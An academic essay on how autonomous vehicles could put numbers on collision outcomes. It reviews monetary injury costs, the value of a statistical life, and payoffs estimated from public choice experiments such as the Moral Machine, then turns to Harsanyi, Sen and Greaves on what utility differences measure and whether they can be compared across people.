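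The next step converts injuries into money, using a study of collision costs in Alberta's capital region. A death costs $136,260, an injury $38,975 and an escape without injury $59. Wu considers two ways to apply these figures, and one of the thesis's own illustrations shows how far apart they can be. A person has a 40% chance of no injury, a 35% chance of injury and a 25% chance of death. One method prices only the most likely result, which is no injury, so the cost is $59. The other takes the expected cost:

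0.40 × $59 + 0.35 × $38,975 + 0.25 × $136,260 ≈ $47,730.

The first method treats a one-in-four chance of death as zero. It may be adequate for checking predictions, but a vehicle should not use it to choose between manoeuvres.

In the Alberta figures, medical care costs more for a death than for an injury, the reverse of the US data. Which costs more depends on how long patients survive and on whether the data separate critical injuries from milder ones. Wu uses a single injury category, priced at the average of major and minor injuries.

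The more serious problem is that Wu's costs include no value for lost quality of life, and only short-term losses of work. They make a death only 3.5 times as bad as an injury. By the US totals in Blincoe and colleagues, a death is about 60 times as bad as the average non-fatal injury. A vehicle using Wu's costs would accept up to a 29% chance of killing someone to avoid certainly injuring them, compared with less than 2% using the US figures.

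The owner chooses whether the vehicle minimises the cost to its own occupants ("ethical egoism") or to everyone in the collision ("utilitarianism"). These settings resemble insider-first and outsider-first priorities, although the utilitarian one gives outsiders only equal weight. After Wu's filtering, the records cover drivers, passengers, cyclists and motorcyclists but no pedestrians, so the models were not trained on the kind of collision in the crossing game.

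*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) considers a car with two occupants that must hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians. In the worked example, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second when it begins braking about 10 metres away. It slows at 5 metres per second squared and hits at 17.3 metres per second, or about 62 km/h.

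They then compare two kinds of harm. For the occupants, they measure how far the front of the car crumples, and count more than 0.59 metres as high risk because the damage may reach the cabin. For the pedestrians, they measure impact speed. They convert both to a common scale of harm using fuzzy sets, which let a crash belong partly to one category of severity and partly to the next. They give every life equal value, and the car takes the path with the lower harm on that scale.

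Mechanics can predict the crumpling and the speed of impact, but not which amount of crumpling is as bad as which speed. Injury data can partly settle this by showing how likely each is to kill. The designer must still judge how bad the injuries are, and she does so when she draws the two cost curves. Using an abstract cost instead of dollars doesn't avoid this judgement and may make it harder to notice.

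### Money as a moral scale

The best argument for pricing collisions in money is that a vehicle needs some exchange rate between time and risk. If it slows down for every small chance of harm, it will hardly move, and whenever it doesn't slow down, it accepts a risk to save time. Governments also trade time against risk. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that safety rules sometimes slow people down, and the department has official values for both travel time and lives. A NHTSA report estimates that US vehicle safety standards cost over $1 trillion from 1968 to 2019 and produced benefits, including quality of life, worth $17.3 trillion, a comparison that requires a common scale.

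Dollar figures are also easier to criticise than bare payoffs. A reader can ask why a passenger's time should be worth $20 an hour, or look up what a broken leg costs, but has no way to check a payoff of −0.1.

However, the value of a statistical life is estimated from how people trade money against small risks, and it becomes doubtful as the risk grows. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death would probably not accept $14.2 million to die. The figure suits the choice between *b* and *d*, where the trade-off is between a small added risk and a short delay. It is much less suitable for deciding who should be hit when somebody is certain to die.

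Whether people agreed to the risk also matters. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) defends such values by noting that people already consider injury and death when they choose jobs and products. But a roofer who takes a dangerous job gets higher pay, while a pedestrian gets nothing for the risk that a passing vehicle imposes on her. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. Using a single official value for everyone avoids ranking rich pedestrians above poor ones, but departing from what individuals would pay is a moral decision.

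Blincoe and colleagues say that economic costs alone should not be the basis for comparing costs and benefits, and that society can be justified in relieving suffering for its own sake.

Dollar costs give no priority to passengers or to people outside the vehicle. A designer who wants one has to add it, for example by doubling the cost of injuries to people in the street. At the US figures, a vehicle without that weight would choose a serious injury to a pedestrian, at $2.0 million, over a severe injury to a passenger, at $3.6 million. With the weight, the pedestrian's injury counts as $4.1 million, so the vehicle protects the pedestrian instead. The designer can't work out from hospital bills and court awards whether two is the right weight, but if she states it separately from the costs, other people can at least see it and object.

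## Estimating payoffs from people's choices

A designer who can't find the right weight for pedestrians in hospital bills or court awards could look for it in people's choices. Researchers have asked many people which of two groups a car should hit, and have put smaller groups of participants in virtual cars or in front of real cars. Each choice only ranks one outcome above another. To get cardinal payoffs from these choices, statisticians look at how often people contradict one another or themselves.

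### How inconsistency supplies a scale

In a random-choice model, every outcome has a fixed payoff, but each time somebody chooses, a random disturbance raises or lowers it, and she picks whichever outcome comes out higher at that moment. The disturbance stands for moods, slips of attention and anything else the modeller leaves out. If two payoffs are close, small disturbances will often reverse the choice, and if they are far apart, reversals will be rare. In the logistic version of the model, the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

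1 / (1 + exp(*u(y)* − *u(x)*)).

Solving for the payoffs gives

*u(x)* − *u(y)* = ln(share choosing *x* / share choosing *y*).

If 73% of choices favour *x*, the ratio of the shares is about 2.7, and the estimated difference is about 1. If 88% favour *x*, the difference is about 2. Engineers who learn rewards from human feedback often use the same formula.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, work mainly with an older version, in which the disturbances follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The two versions give different numbers for the same choices:

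| Share choosing *x* | Difference, logistic model | Difference, normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 100% | No finite value | No finite value |

The unit in each column is the size of the disturbance, which the modeller fixes in advance. Doubling this size would double every payoff difference without changing any prediction. The shape of the disturbance matters more. The payoff difference behind a 99.9% preference is about seven times the difference behind a 73% preference under the logistic model, but about five times under the normal model. Real data seldom include enough near-unanimous choices to show which shape is right.

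A designer can check one of the model's predictions. If 73% of people choose *x* over *y* and 73% choose *y* over *z*, each logistic difference is about 1. The two add up to about 2, so about 88% should choose *x* over *z*. If only 60% do, no set of payoffs in the model will fit all three results.

Even when the model fits, its numbers measure how consistently people choose. Nearly everybody would rather a pedestrian got one bruise than two, so the estimated gap between those outcomes is huge. People might split evenly over whether losing a hand is worse than losing a foot, which would make the gap zero. To treat these gaps as differences in moral value, a designer has to assume that people waver only because outcomes are close in value, and that the same difference in value produces the same amount of wavering in every comparison. She also has to decide whether to measure variation within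 a person or between people. A 73% share for *x* may come from one person who changes her mind, or from a population in which 73% always choose *x* and the rest never do.

When everyone chooses the same option, the estimated payoff difference grows without limit, because a larger difference always fits the choices slightly better. Analysts often prevent this by penalising large values. The estimate is then finite, but its size depends on the penalty.

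The share of people who choose an option doesn't measure its value, as Noothigattu and colleagues point out about a study of kidney patients. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it doesn't follow that the young patient has nine times the value to society.

### Choices between certain outcomes

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017), 105 people, most of them students or visitors to a philosophy conference, drove a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane, and the driver had to choose which to hit. The 17 obstacles included people, animals, objects and groups, and some trials left one lane empty. Each participant made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

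The study's main model gives each obstacle a single number, its "value of life", and applies the logistic formula to the difference between two such numbers. When drivers had four seconds to decide, the estimated value was 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. The difference of 0.64 corresponds to a predicted 65.5% chance that a driver spares the boy. Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, the ratio of the two values does not mean that a boy is worth 1.3 men.

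This model correctly predicted 91.6% of the choices that were not used to fit it. A model with a separate number for each of the 153 pairs predicted 89.3%, and it ranked the animals in a circle, with the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat, probably by chance, since there were about six choices per pair. But a much simpler model, with one value for each of five categories such as humans and animals, predicted 91.2%, and Sütfeld and colleagues preferred it on a standard criterion that penalises extra numbers. Their data therefore don't establish that drivers valued the boy above the man. The individual values can also conflict with direct comparisons. A woman's estimated value was 1.79, below a man's, so the model predicted that drivers would hit the man in about 42% of choices between the two, but they hit him in four out of five.

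Drivers also tended to stay in the lane they started in. With two equally valued obstacles, the estimated effect would keep them there about 62% of the time. This may reflect a moral preference for allowing harm over doing it, or it may be inertia, and the size of the effect doesn't distinguish between the two.

The range of estimated values fell by half when people had only one second to decide, presumably because they made more mistakes and not because they valued human lives half as much. When one lane was empty, they hit the obstacle in the other lane in 2.8% of trials with four seconds and 12% with one second. Under the logistic formula, those rates put an empty lane about 3.5 above a typical obstacle with four seconds and 2.0 above it with one. More slips on the arrow keys are therefore enough to shrink the estimated gap by over two fifths.

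Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that a value-of-life scale could help a car choose between almost certainly killing a dog and taking a 5% risk of injuring a person. The natural calculation multiplies the loss from injuring a person by 0.05 and compares the result with the loss from killing the dog. Both losses have to be measured relative to a clear road, so their estimated sizes depend on how often people press the wrong key. Nobody in the study chose between a certain harm and a risky one, so we can't tell from its results which gambles people would accept. Sütfeld and colleagues list the effect of different collision probabilities among the questions for further work.

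The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, collected choices of the same kind on a far larger scale. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups could be passengers or pedestrians, the pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally, and there were 20 kinds of character, from a pregnant woman to a dog. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these choices, by 1,303,778 people, to build a system that decides such dilemmas by a kind of vote:

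1. Give each voter a weight for every feature of an outcome, such as the number of children killed or whether the victims are passengers. The payoff of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features.
2. Estimate each voter's weights from her own choices, using the normal model.
3. Average the weights over all voters.
4. In a dilemma, choose the outcome with the highest payoff by the averaged weights.

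The weight on passengers and pedestrians corresponds to the difference between vehicles that protect the people inside first and vehicles that protect the people outside first when somebody has to die. The last step needs only the order of the averaged payoffs. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, once a single model of this type represents the voters, the outcome with the highest payoff wins under a broad class of voting rules, which treat all voters and all options alike and never penalise an option for rising in somebody's ranking.

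The averaging step depends on the size of the payoffs. Suppose two voters choose *x* over *y* 80% of the time, and a third chooses *y* 99% of the time. Their payoff differences in the normal model are 0.84, 0.84 and −2.33, which average −0.21, so the system picks *y*. Yet two of the three voters usually choose *x*, and *x* would win about 54% of the time if one voter were picked at random to decide each time. A more consistent voter has larger weights and so more influence. In practice, such reversals seem to be rare. Noothigattu and colleagues compared their system with a slower method that samples individual voters' rankings, and the two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

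That comparison tests the averaging but assumes the individual estimates are sound, and they are unreliable. The average voter answered about 14 questions, while the model has 23 features. With fewer answers than weights, some set of weights will usually predict all of a voter's answers correctly, and scaling those weights up will make the answers even more probable under the model. Her answers alone therefore can't determine how large the weights should be. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few, and point to later work that assumes the voters' weights all come from a common distribution. This assumption improves predictions and keeps each voter's estimated weights finite by using information from the other voters.

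The Moral Machine didn't include probabilities or degrees of harm, which Noothigattu and colleagues count among its limitations. A designer therefore can't use its weights to work out how small a risk to a pedestrian would justify a short delay, and whether *b* > *d* depends on this.

### Choices between risks

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the risk of injury. Online participants, each in the role of the driver, programmed a car that would meet five pedestrians in a tunnel. The car could either swerve into the wall, endangering the driver, or continue towards the pedestrians. A computer script played three other drivers who supposedly faced the same decision.

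In the first experiment, 94 people decided at five levels of risk, from a 10% to a 90% chance of serious injury, and the risk was always the same for the driver as for the pedestrians. Most chose to swerve, but fewer did so as the shared risk rose. Let *D* be the loss if the driver is hurt and *P* the loss if the pedestrians are. At risk *r*, the expected loss is *rD* for swerving and *rP* for continuing. Since *r* multiplies both, somebody who goes by expected payoff should make the same choice at 10% as at 90%, which makes the drop in swerving hard to explain with expected payoffs.

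Random disturbances don't easily explain the result either. When *r* is small, the two expected losses are close together, so disturbances should push choices towards an even split. Since most people preferred to swerve, swerving should have become more common as the risk rose. Perhaps participants got some satisfaction from doing the decent thing, which counted for more when little was at stake. They may also have violated the independence axiom, as people do in Allais's problem. A designer could add the satisfaction to the payoffs, but could not represent the violation by changing them.

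The second experiment, with 276 new participants, combined risks of 10%, 50% and 90% to the driver with the same three risks to the pedestrians. More people swerved when the pedestrians' risk was higher or the driver's was lower.

In the third, 111 people chose, for each of five levels of risk to the driver, whether the car should always continue, always swerve, or swerve only when the risk to the pedestrians exceeded a threshold they set. This threshold works much like a standard gamble. A participant who faces a 50% risk and sets the threshold at 40% treats harm to the five pedestrians as 50/40, or 1.25, times as bad as harm to herself. If she counted all six people equally and added up their losses, she would set the threshold at 10%.

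The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it. De Melo and colleagues conclude from this that people will swerve even when the pedestrians' risk is lower than their own. But a threshold only slightly below the driver's risk would imply that people give each of the five pedestrians little more than a fifth of the weight they give the driver. De Melo and colleagues call swerving the "utilitarian" choice, though they concede in a footnote that the label may not fit when the pedestrians' risk is low. For example, if the driver's risk is 90% and each pedestrian's is 10%, swerving leads to 0.9 expected injuries and continuing to only 0.5.

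The fourth experiment kept the driver's risk at 90% and told 200 people what earlier participants had supposedly done. One group heard that 55%, 70% or 85% had swerved, depending on the risk to the pedestrians, and the other heard 5%, 20% or 35%. People swerved more often when they believed that others did, but many in the second group still swerved, which counts against Gogoll and Müller's prediction that selfish drivers would lead everyone else to act selfishly too. The test is limited because each person made only three decisions and the experiment attached no payoffs to what the other drivers did. It is clearer evidence of conformity than of strategic reasoning. Payoffs estimated from the same person's choices might therefore differ between a town of considerate drivers and a town of selfish ones.

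A serious injury, or a 90% risk of one, is a remote prospect for someone filling in a form. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), the survey mentioned earlier in connection with ethics settings, used a more ordinary situation. A self-driving car travels between two other road users, and the participant chooses one of 99 positions for it, from left to right. Moving the car closer to one road user makes a collision with them more likely, and any collision kills everyone involved. The overall chance of a collision is lowest in the middle position.

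Participants left the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle when each neighbouring car held one person. When one neighbouring car held more people, they moved the self-driving car towards the other, accepting a higher chance of a crash so that a crash would be less deadly. The shift grew by about two positions for each additional passenger. To check that people had understood, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 participants to minimise the chance of an accident, and these participants placed the car at 49.5 on average.

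In principle, such positions reveal cardinal payoffs. Suppose that the self-driving car is empty, one neighbour carries *n* people and the other carries one, and the chance of hitting each neighbour falls exponentially with distance at a rate *k*. Somebody who wants the fewest expected deaths should move the car

ln(*n*) / 2*k*

away from the middle. An analyst who knew *k* could work backwards from a participant's chosen position to the weight she gave to the extra lives. But participants saw the chances as red bars, and were told only that the overall risk was very small. Their positions show that they would trade probability against severity, and in which direction, but are a weak basis for an exact exchange rate.

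The shift was similar when participants imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, and Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain deaths. But the results are also consistent with people counting their own lives equally with others', so they don't show that people count their own lives for less. A passenger who counted her own life equally would still move away from the fuller car, because she would die in either collision. With five people on one side and one on the other, her shift should be about a third smaller than if the self-driving car were empty. The estimated shifts were 2.33 positions per additional passenger for the empty car and 2.03 with the participant aboard, and the standard errors, near 0.6, are too large to rule out a drop of a third.

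Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than car passengers, although a collision was equally fatal for both. Krügel and Uhl compare this with a weak preference for pedestrians in the published Moral Machine results. They suggest that giving cyclists more room could be justified because a cyclist imposes less risk on others. A payoff that depended only on deaths would not capture this preference. Their sample was representative of Germany, but only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both control questions correctly and took part, so the final group may have been less representative.

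### Pricing a crash in seconds

In a third group of experiments, people play against an opponent whose next move they can't be sure of. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model behind them, sequential chicken, which Soni and Fox later used with a real vehicle. Two players approach a crossing point and choose at each turn whether to move one square or two. A crash lowers both players' payoffs, and each turn of delay lowers them slightly. The modeller works backwards from the crossing point, solving a small game at each pair of positions and using its expected payoffs in the game one turn earlier. In the solution, players choose at random and become more likely to yield as they get closer.

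These probabilities depend only on the ratio of the crash payoff to the delay payoff, since doubling both only changes the unit. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the fitted parameter as this ratio. Soni and Fox express it in seconds of lost time.

The first estimates were implausible as values for real injuries. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, had 16 people play the model in pairs as a board game, revealing cards marked 1 or 2. In some rounds, the first to cross won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither won any if they collided. The crash penalty that best fit their choices was close to zero. The players seemed to care more about winning than about a collision between two counters, and offering chocolates led to more collisions.

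People were more careful in virtual reality than in the laboratory games. In *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Merat, Camara and colleagues, 2024, first presented in 2019), participants valued avoiding a collision about eight times as much as saving 0.02 seconds, or about 0.16 seconds per crash. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, also found more caution than in the laboratory games, which they call unrealistic. They used virtual reality mainly to look for a driving style that pedestrians found comfortable. Soni and Fox's (2026) estimate of three seconds per crash is the first in this line of work to use a physical self-driving vehicle. At $20 an hour, three seconds is worth less than two cents, while Blincoe and colleagues assign $60,456 to a minor injury.

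The figure may be low partly because the model applies the crash penalty whenever both players are at or next to the point where their paths meet, which includes near misses. Soni and Fox propose separate penalties for contact and near misses in future.

The three-second estimate may also not measure the pedestrian's own payoff. In a mixed equilibrium, as in the crossing game, a pedestrian yields just often enough to make the vehicle indifferent between its options, so her behaviour reveals the vehicle's cost of a crash. Soni and Fox avoid the problem by assuming that both players have the same costs. But they had programmed the vehicle with a crash cost of 100 seconds, based on earlier studies, and then fitted a cost of three seconds to the pedestrians. They note the mismatch and suggest modelling each player's uncertainty about the other's costs. Until someone does that, the estimate could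 reflect either the pedestrians' own cost of a collision or what they believed the vehicle's cost to be.

These experiments involve risk, so in principle they could show which gambles people accept. But De Melo and colleagues told participants the probabilities, whereas the probabilities in sequential chicken come from assuming that everyone plays the equilibrium. If a pedestrian thought the vehicle was more likely to yield than the model implies, her optimism would appear in the fitted payoffs as indifference to being hit.

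### Objections to asking the public

Nobody is hurt in any of these studies, and people may choose differently when somebody could be. Sütfeld and colleagues recount an experiment on the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a train and save five people. About 10% approved of pushing him when they read the story, but up to 70% pushed him in virtual reality. The medium seems to matter less for road dilemmas. *How does the method change what we measure?* reports two studies in which text and virtual reality led to largely the same choices. This supports using inexpensive text surveys, although the crashes were imaginary in both media. Soni and Fox's participants did face a moving vehicle, but they knew that someone could stop it.

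The studies also force people to choose. The Moral Machine's car has no brakes, and Sütfeld's drivers couldn't slow down even with four seconds' warning. A respondent who thinks gender should never decide who dies still has to pick the man or the woman, and the model counts her pick as a preference. If she picks at random, her answers look the same as those of someone who values the two equally. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that their system would step in only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma and every legal rule had failed. That limits the harm the system could do, but it doesn't change what the forced answers mean. Krügel and Uhl's slider handles this better because participants can leave the car in the middle to avoid favouring anybody.

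An average may also describe nobody. In their third experiment, de Melo and colleagues scored "always swerve" as a threshold of 0 and "always continue" as 100, so an average of 40 could come from a group in which 60% always swerve, 40% always continue, and no one would switch at 40. Similarly, if half the voters always protect passengers and the other half always protect pedestrians equally strongly, the averaged model puts zero weight on the distinction every voter cared about. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising voters with several typical models instead of one, but their theorem about voting rules wouldn't cover that case. Averaging still seems defensible for a public rule, because compromise is the point of a vote and a policy may be fair without being anyone's favourite. But that doesn't justify describing the averaged payoffs as what people believe.

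The most basic disagreement is over whether a choice can be right because it is popular. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, said the experiment was meant to be purely descriptive, but that he and two colleagues also proposed using its data to automate decisions. The paper questions using such data as a benchmark for whether a machine behaves ethically. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system makes "credible" decisions, and never directly equate these with ethical ones.

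Noothigattu and colleagues answer that philosophers have debated the correct principles for centuries, and autonomous vehicles need a way to decide before that debate is settled. They would add ethical and legal principles as people come to agree on them, and use the vote where those principles don't settle the choice. They also quote Conitzer and colleagues' suggestion that combining many people's views may cancel out individual moral mistakes. Krügel and Uhl's defence is that imposing a risk may be acceptable if there is a consensus behind it, and that a representative sample could help to build one.

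Averaging cancels voters' mistakes only if the mistakes point in different directions. If most voters share a prejudice, averaging a million votes gives a very precise estimate of that prejudice. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. A designer can delete those features before anybody votes, and many people would want her to. But *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* observes that leaving a feature out is itself an ethical choice, as when the Moral Machine omitted race and ethnicity.

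## Measuring how much worse an outcome is, and for whom

Averaging the payoffs of a million voters assumes that a difference of 1 means the same for each of them. A vehicle that weighs a pedestrian's injury against a passenger's delay makes a similar assumption about two people. Even for one person, it isn't obvious what the gaps between payoffs measure. Yoo and Slavkovik take their payoffs to express intensity of preference, and add that a modeller can represent a vehicle's priorities by attaching moral weights to a shared set of base payoffs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports the claim about intensity only if "intensity" is defined by preferences between gambles, and it provides no weights for comparing people.

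### Two kinds of measurable utility

In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility a person gets from a small gain is inversely proportional to her wealth. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 then adds as much utility as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Bernoulli used these utilities to judge gambles, but they measure how much better off the money makes someone, which has the same meaning when no gamble is involved.

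Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead derived their payoffs from preferences between gambles. Both kinds of number are cardinal and are called "utility", so they are easy to confuse. The economist Daniel Ellsberg distinguished them in his 1954 article "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'". Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit him as the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the idea. Utility in the classic sense is an amount of satisfaction, which a person might compare by introspection, while in the newer sense it is an index of which gambles she will take.

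Suppose someone prefers a sure $50,000 to an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. In the newer sense of utility, the first $50,000 must add more to her utility than the second. In the classic sense, the two might add the same amount, and she may just dislike risk.

The same ambiguity affects the crossing. Two designers might both choose the earlier payoffs of 0 for a possible collision, 0.9 for yielding and 1 for a clear road, because they want the vehicle to accept up to a one-in-ten risk rather than yield. The first thinks the value of yielding is 90% of the way from a possible collision to a clear road. The second thinks it is only 81% of the way, but she wants the vehicle to be cautious about gambles, so she takes the square root of each outcome's value before averaging. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so the designers use the same payoffs and their vehicles make the same choice in every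 situation. Yet the first designer thinks the step from a possible collision to yielding is nine times the step from yielding to a clear road, while the second thinks it is about four times.

### Harsanyi's sum and Sen's objection

From the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi used payoffs of the newer kind to defend utilitarianism, which judges states of affairs by their total well-being. Earlier utilitarians had given little reason for adding people's well-being together, as opposed to combining it in some other way. The philosopher Hilary Greaves reviews his argument and the resistance to it in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (2016). Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, as Greaves sets it out, has three conditions:

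1. The overall ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms for expected payoffs.
2. Each person's ranking of gambles, by how good they are for her, satisfies them too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Given these conditions, each person's payoffs can be scaled so that their sum matches the overall ranking. The reason is fairly simple when there are plenty of outcomes to compare. By the third condition, two options that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, so the overall payoff depends only on the individual ones. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, the overall payoff of the toss is the average of the two overall payoffs, and each person's expected payoff is the average of her own two payoffs. A sure outcome that gave everyone those averages would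 be as good for each person as the toss, and so as good overall. Its overall payoff is therefore also the average of the two overall payoffs. Because this holds for any two outcomes, the overall payoff is a weighted sum of the individual payoffs, plus a constant.

A planner that ranks manoeuvres by the worst-off person must violate one of the conditions. Suppose one manoeuvre amounts to a coin toss that gives one of two people a payoff of 1 and the other 0, while a second manoeuvre gives each of them 0.4 for certain. If the planner compares final payoffs, it chooses the second manoeuvre, because the toss always leaves somebody with 0. But both people would prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected payoff of 0.5, so this choice violates the third condition. If the planner compares expected payoffs instead, it chooses the toss but violates the first condition, because it ranks both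 possible results of the toss as equally bad (somebody gets 0) and yet ranks the toss itself above either result.

Some people would accept this second violation. Greaves cites the economist Peter Diamond among those who question whether an overall ranking should satisfy the axioms at all. If a car must hit one of two people, many would find a coin toss fairer than always hitting the person on the left, although the toss leads to one of the same two outcomes. Greaves also notes that anyone who thinks equality between people is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the third condition.

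The economist Amartya Sen did not dispute the three conditions. He granted that overall welfare, measured in von Neumann and Morgenstern's way, would be a weighted sum of individual welfare measured the same way. But he saw no obligation to measure welfare like that, because the numbers matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, and somebody who talks about welfare may mean something else. Harsanyi replied that Sen would have everyone act as a utilitarian while using terminology that disguised the fact. In a dialogue Sen wrote to illustrate the dispute, the character who speaks for him says his welfare numbers come from introspection, and that he presumes his opponent's do too.

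The economist John Weymark took up the argument in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012), a chapter first published in 1991. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that this chapter made Sen's critique better known. They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse the critique without examining it further, while those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it.

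Weymark returned to the subject in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He explains that Sen's criticism, and his own formal version of it, treat von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as ordinal, even though it is the standard source of cardinal payoffs. They can do so because an order-preserving transformation changes choices only if a planner applies it before averaging. Suppose the second designer averages her payoffs first and then squares the result. Yielding and the one-in-ten gamble each have an expected payoff of 0.9, so both score 0.81. The vehicle behaves as before, but the scores of the sure outcomes now have the spacing she believes in. The axioms therefore show that expected payoffs can represent a ranking of gambles, but not that they are the only representation. Weymark also considers a proposal by John Broome and Mathias Risse for overcoming Sen's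 objection. He concedes that it identifies a feature of the theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doubts its normative force.

The spacing of the payoffs matters when a planner must maximise total well-being. Suppose one manoeuvre gives two pedestrians payoffs of 0.6 each, and another gives them 1 and 0.1. The sums are 1.2 and 1.1, so the planner chooses the first. If well-being is the square of the payoff, as the second designer believes, the totals are 0.72 and 1.01. In her view, the planner has chosen the manoeuvre with less total well-being, because adding the payoffs gives extra weight to the worse-off pedestrian.

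### What the gaps measure

The best support for the intensity reading comes from the independence axiom. If what happens in one possible future doesn't affect how much is at stake in another, only the size of each stake and its probability matter. The odds at which someone will trade one stake against another are then a natural measure of how large the stakes are to her. Greaves makes the related point that a scale derived from ranking gambles by how good they are is bound to have some connection with how important a change is.

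Other scales are harder to justify. Greaves knows of only three attempts to measure differences in well-being without using gambles. One counts the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states. Another uses whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness, such as the firing rate of some type of neuron. The third treats a life as a sum of separate parts, such as health, education and housing, which works only if the value of each part is independent of the others, and she doubts that it is. There is also no particular reason why the number of levels between two states of happiness should reflect how much the difference matters. The random-choice payoffs in the previous section have a similar weakness, since the gaps between them shrank when drivers had less time and made more mistakes.

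The case for the risk reading rests on the two designers, who disagree about how much better yielding is, though no gamble could reveal which of them is right. A person can, without being confused, judge two improvements equally large and still refuse to risk one for an even chance of the other. On the intensity reading, she must value the improvements differently, even if she says she doesn't.

Greaves thinks there may be no fact for the designers to disagree about. She compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. A cube that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide if "big" refers to side length, but not if it refers to face area or volume, and ordinary talk about size has never settled which. People likewise used words like "well-being" long before decision theory existed, and their usage may have settled which outcomes are better without settling by how much. If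 so, Harsanyi was free to adopt a more precise meaning, much as a physics textbook may stipulate which of two quantities "mass" refers to. Greaves calls her argument for this sketchy and inconclusive, but she thinks it less plausible that the word already had a definite meaning that conflicts with the gambles.

Her defence works for Harsanyi, who said where his numbers came from, but it is less useful to Yoo and Slavkovik. If intensity means only willingness to gamble, payoffs of −0.1 and −0.2 express it only if somebody chose them by considering gambles. Yoo and Slavkovik offer theirs only as an illustration.

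The dispute matters to a vehicle's builder mostly when she collects the numbers. Suppose an ethics panel tells her that the step from a possible collision to yielding is about four times the step from yielding to a clear road, so she enters 0.81 for yielding. A vehicle that maximises expected payoffs will then accept up to a 19% chance of a possible collision to avoid yielding, but a panel that thinks like the second designer wanted a limit of 10%. She can avoid this problem, without deciding what intensity is, by asking the panel what chance of a possible collision it would accept to avoid yielding instead of asking how large the steps are.

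### One scale for several people

Gambles give each person a payoff scale with its own zero and unit, so gambles alone can't be used to compare payoffs between people. Greaves accepts this objection to Harsanyi. Even if each person's payoffs measure her well-being perfectly, Harsanyi's theorem allows any positive weights on those payoffs, so it can't show that everyone should count equally.

Yoo and Slavkovik's moral weights also belong here. A weight has an effect only if it multiplies one person's part of the payoff, such as the pedestrian's injury, before the modeller adds the parts together. In their example, however, the two vehicles' stated payoffs differ only for yielding. If these numbers came from a shared base, the vehicles would give the pedestrian's injury the same weight and the passengers' delay different weights, which isn't what "outsider protection" suggests.

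An example with two people and two options shows how much a rule depends on the choice of scales. Option X gives them payoffs of 0.9 and 0.2, and option Y gives them 0.5 and 0.4. One rule picks the option with the larger sum of payoffs, another picks the option whose worst-off person does better, and a third picks the option with the larger product of payoffs. The table shows which option each rule picks when only the second person's scale changes.

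| Second person's payoffs | X | Y | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.4 | X (1.1 to 0.9) | Y (0.2 to 0.4) | Y (0.18 to 0.20) |
| Multiplied by 4 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.5, 1.6 | Y (1.7 to 2.1) | X (0.8 to 0.5) | Y (0.72 to 0.80) |
| With 0.4 added | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.8 | X (1.5 to 1.3) | X (0.6 to 0.5) | X (0.54 to 0.40) |

All three rows describe the same second person, with the same preferences between gambles. But no rule gives the same answer in every row.

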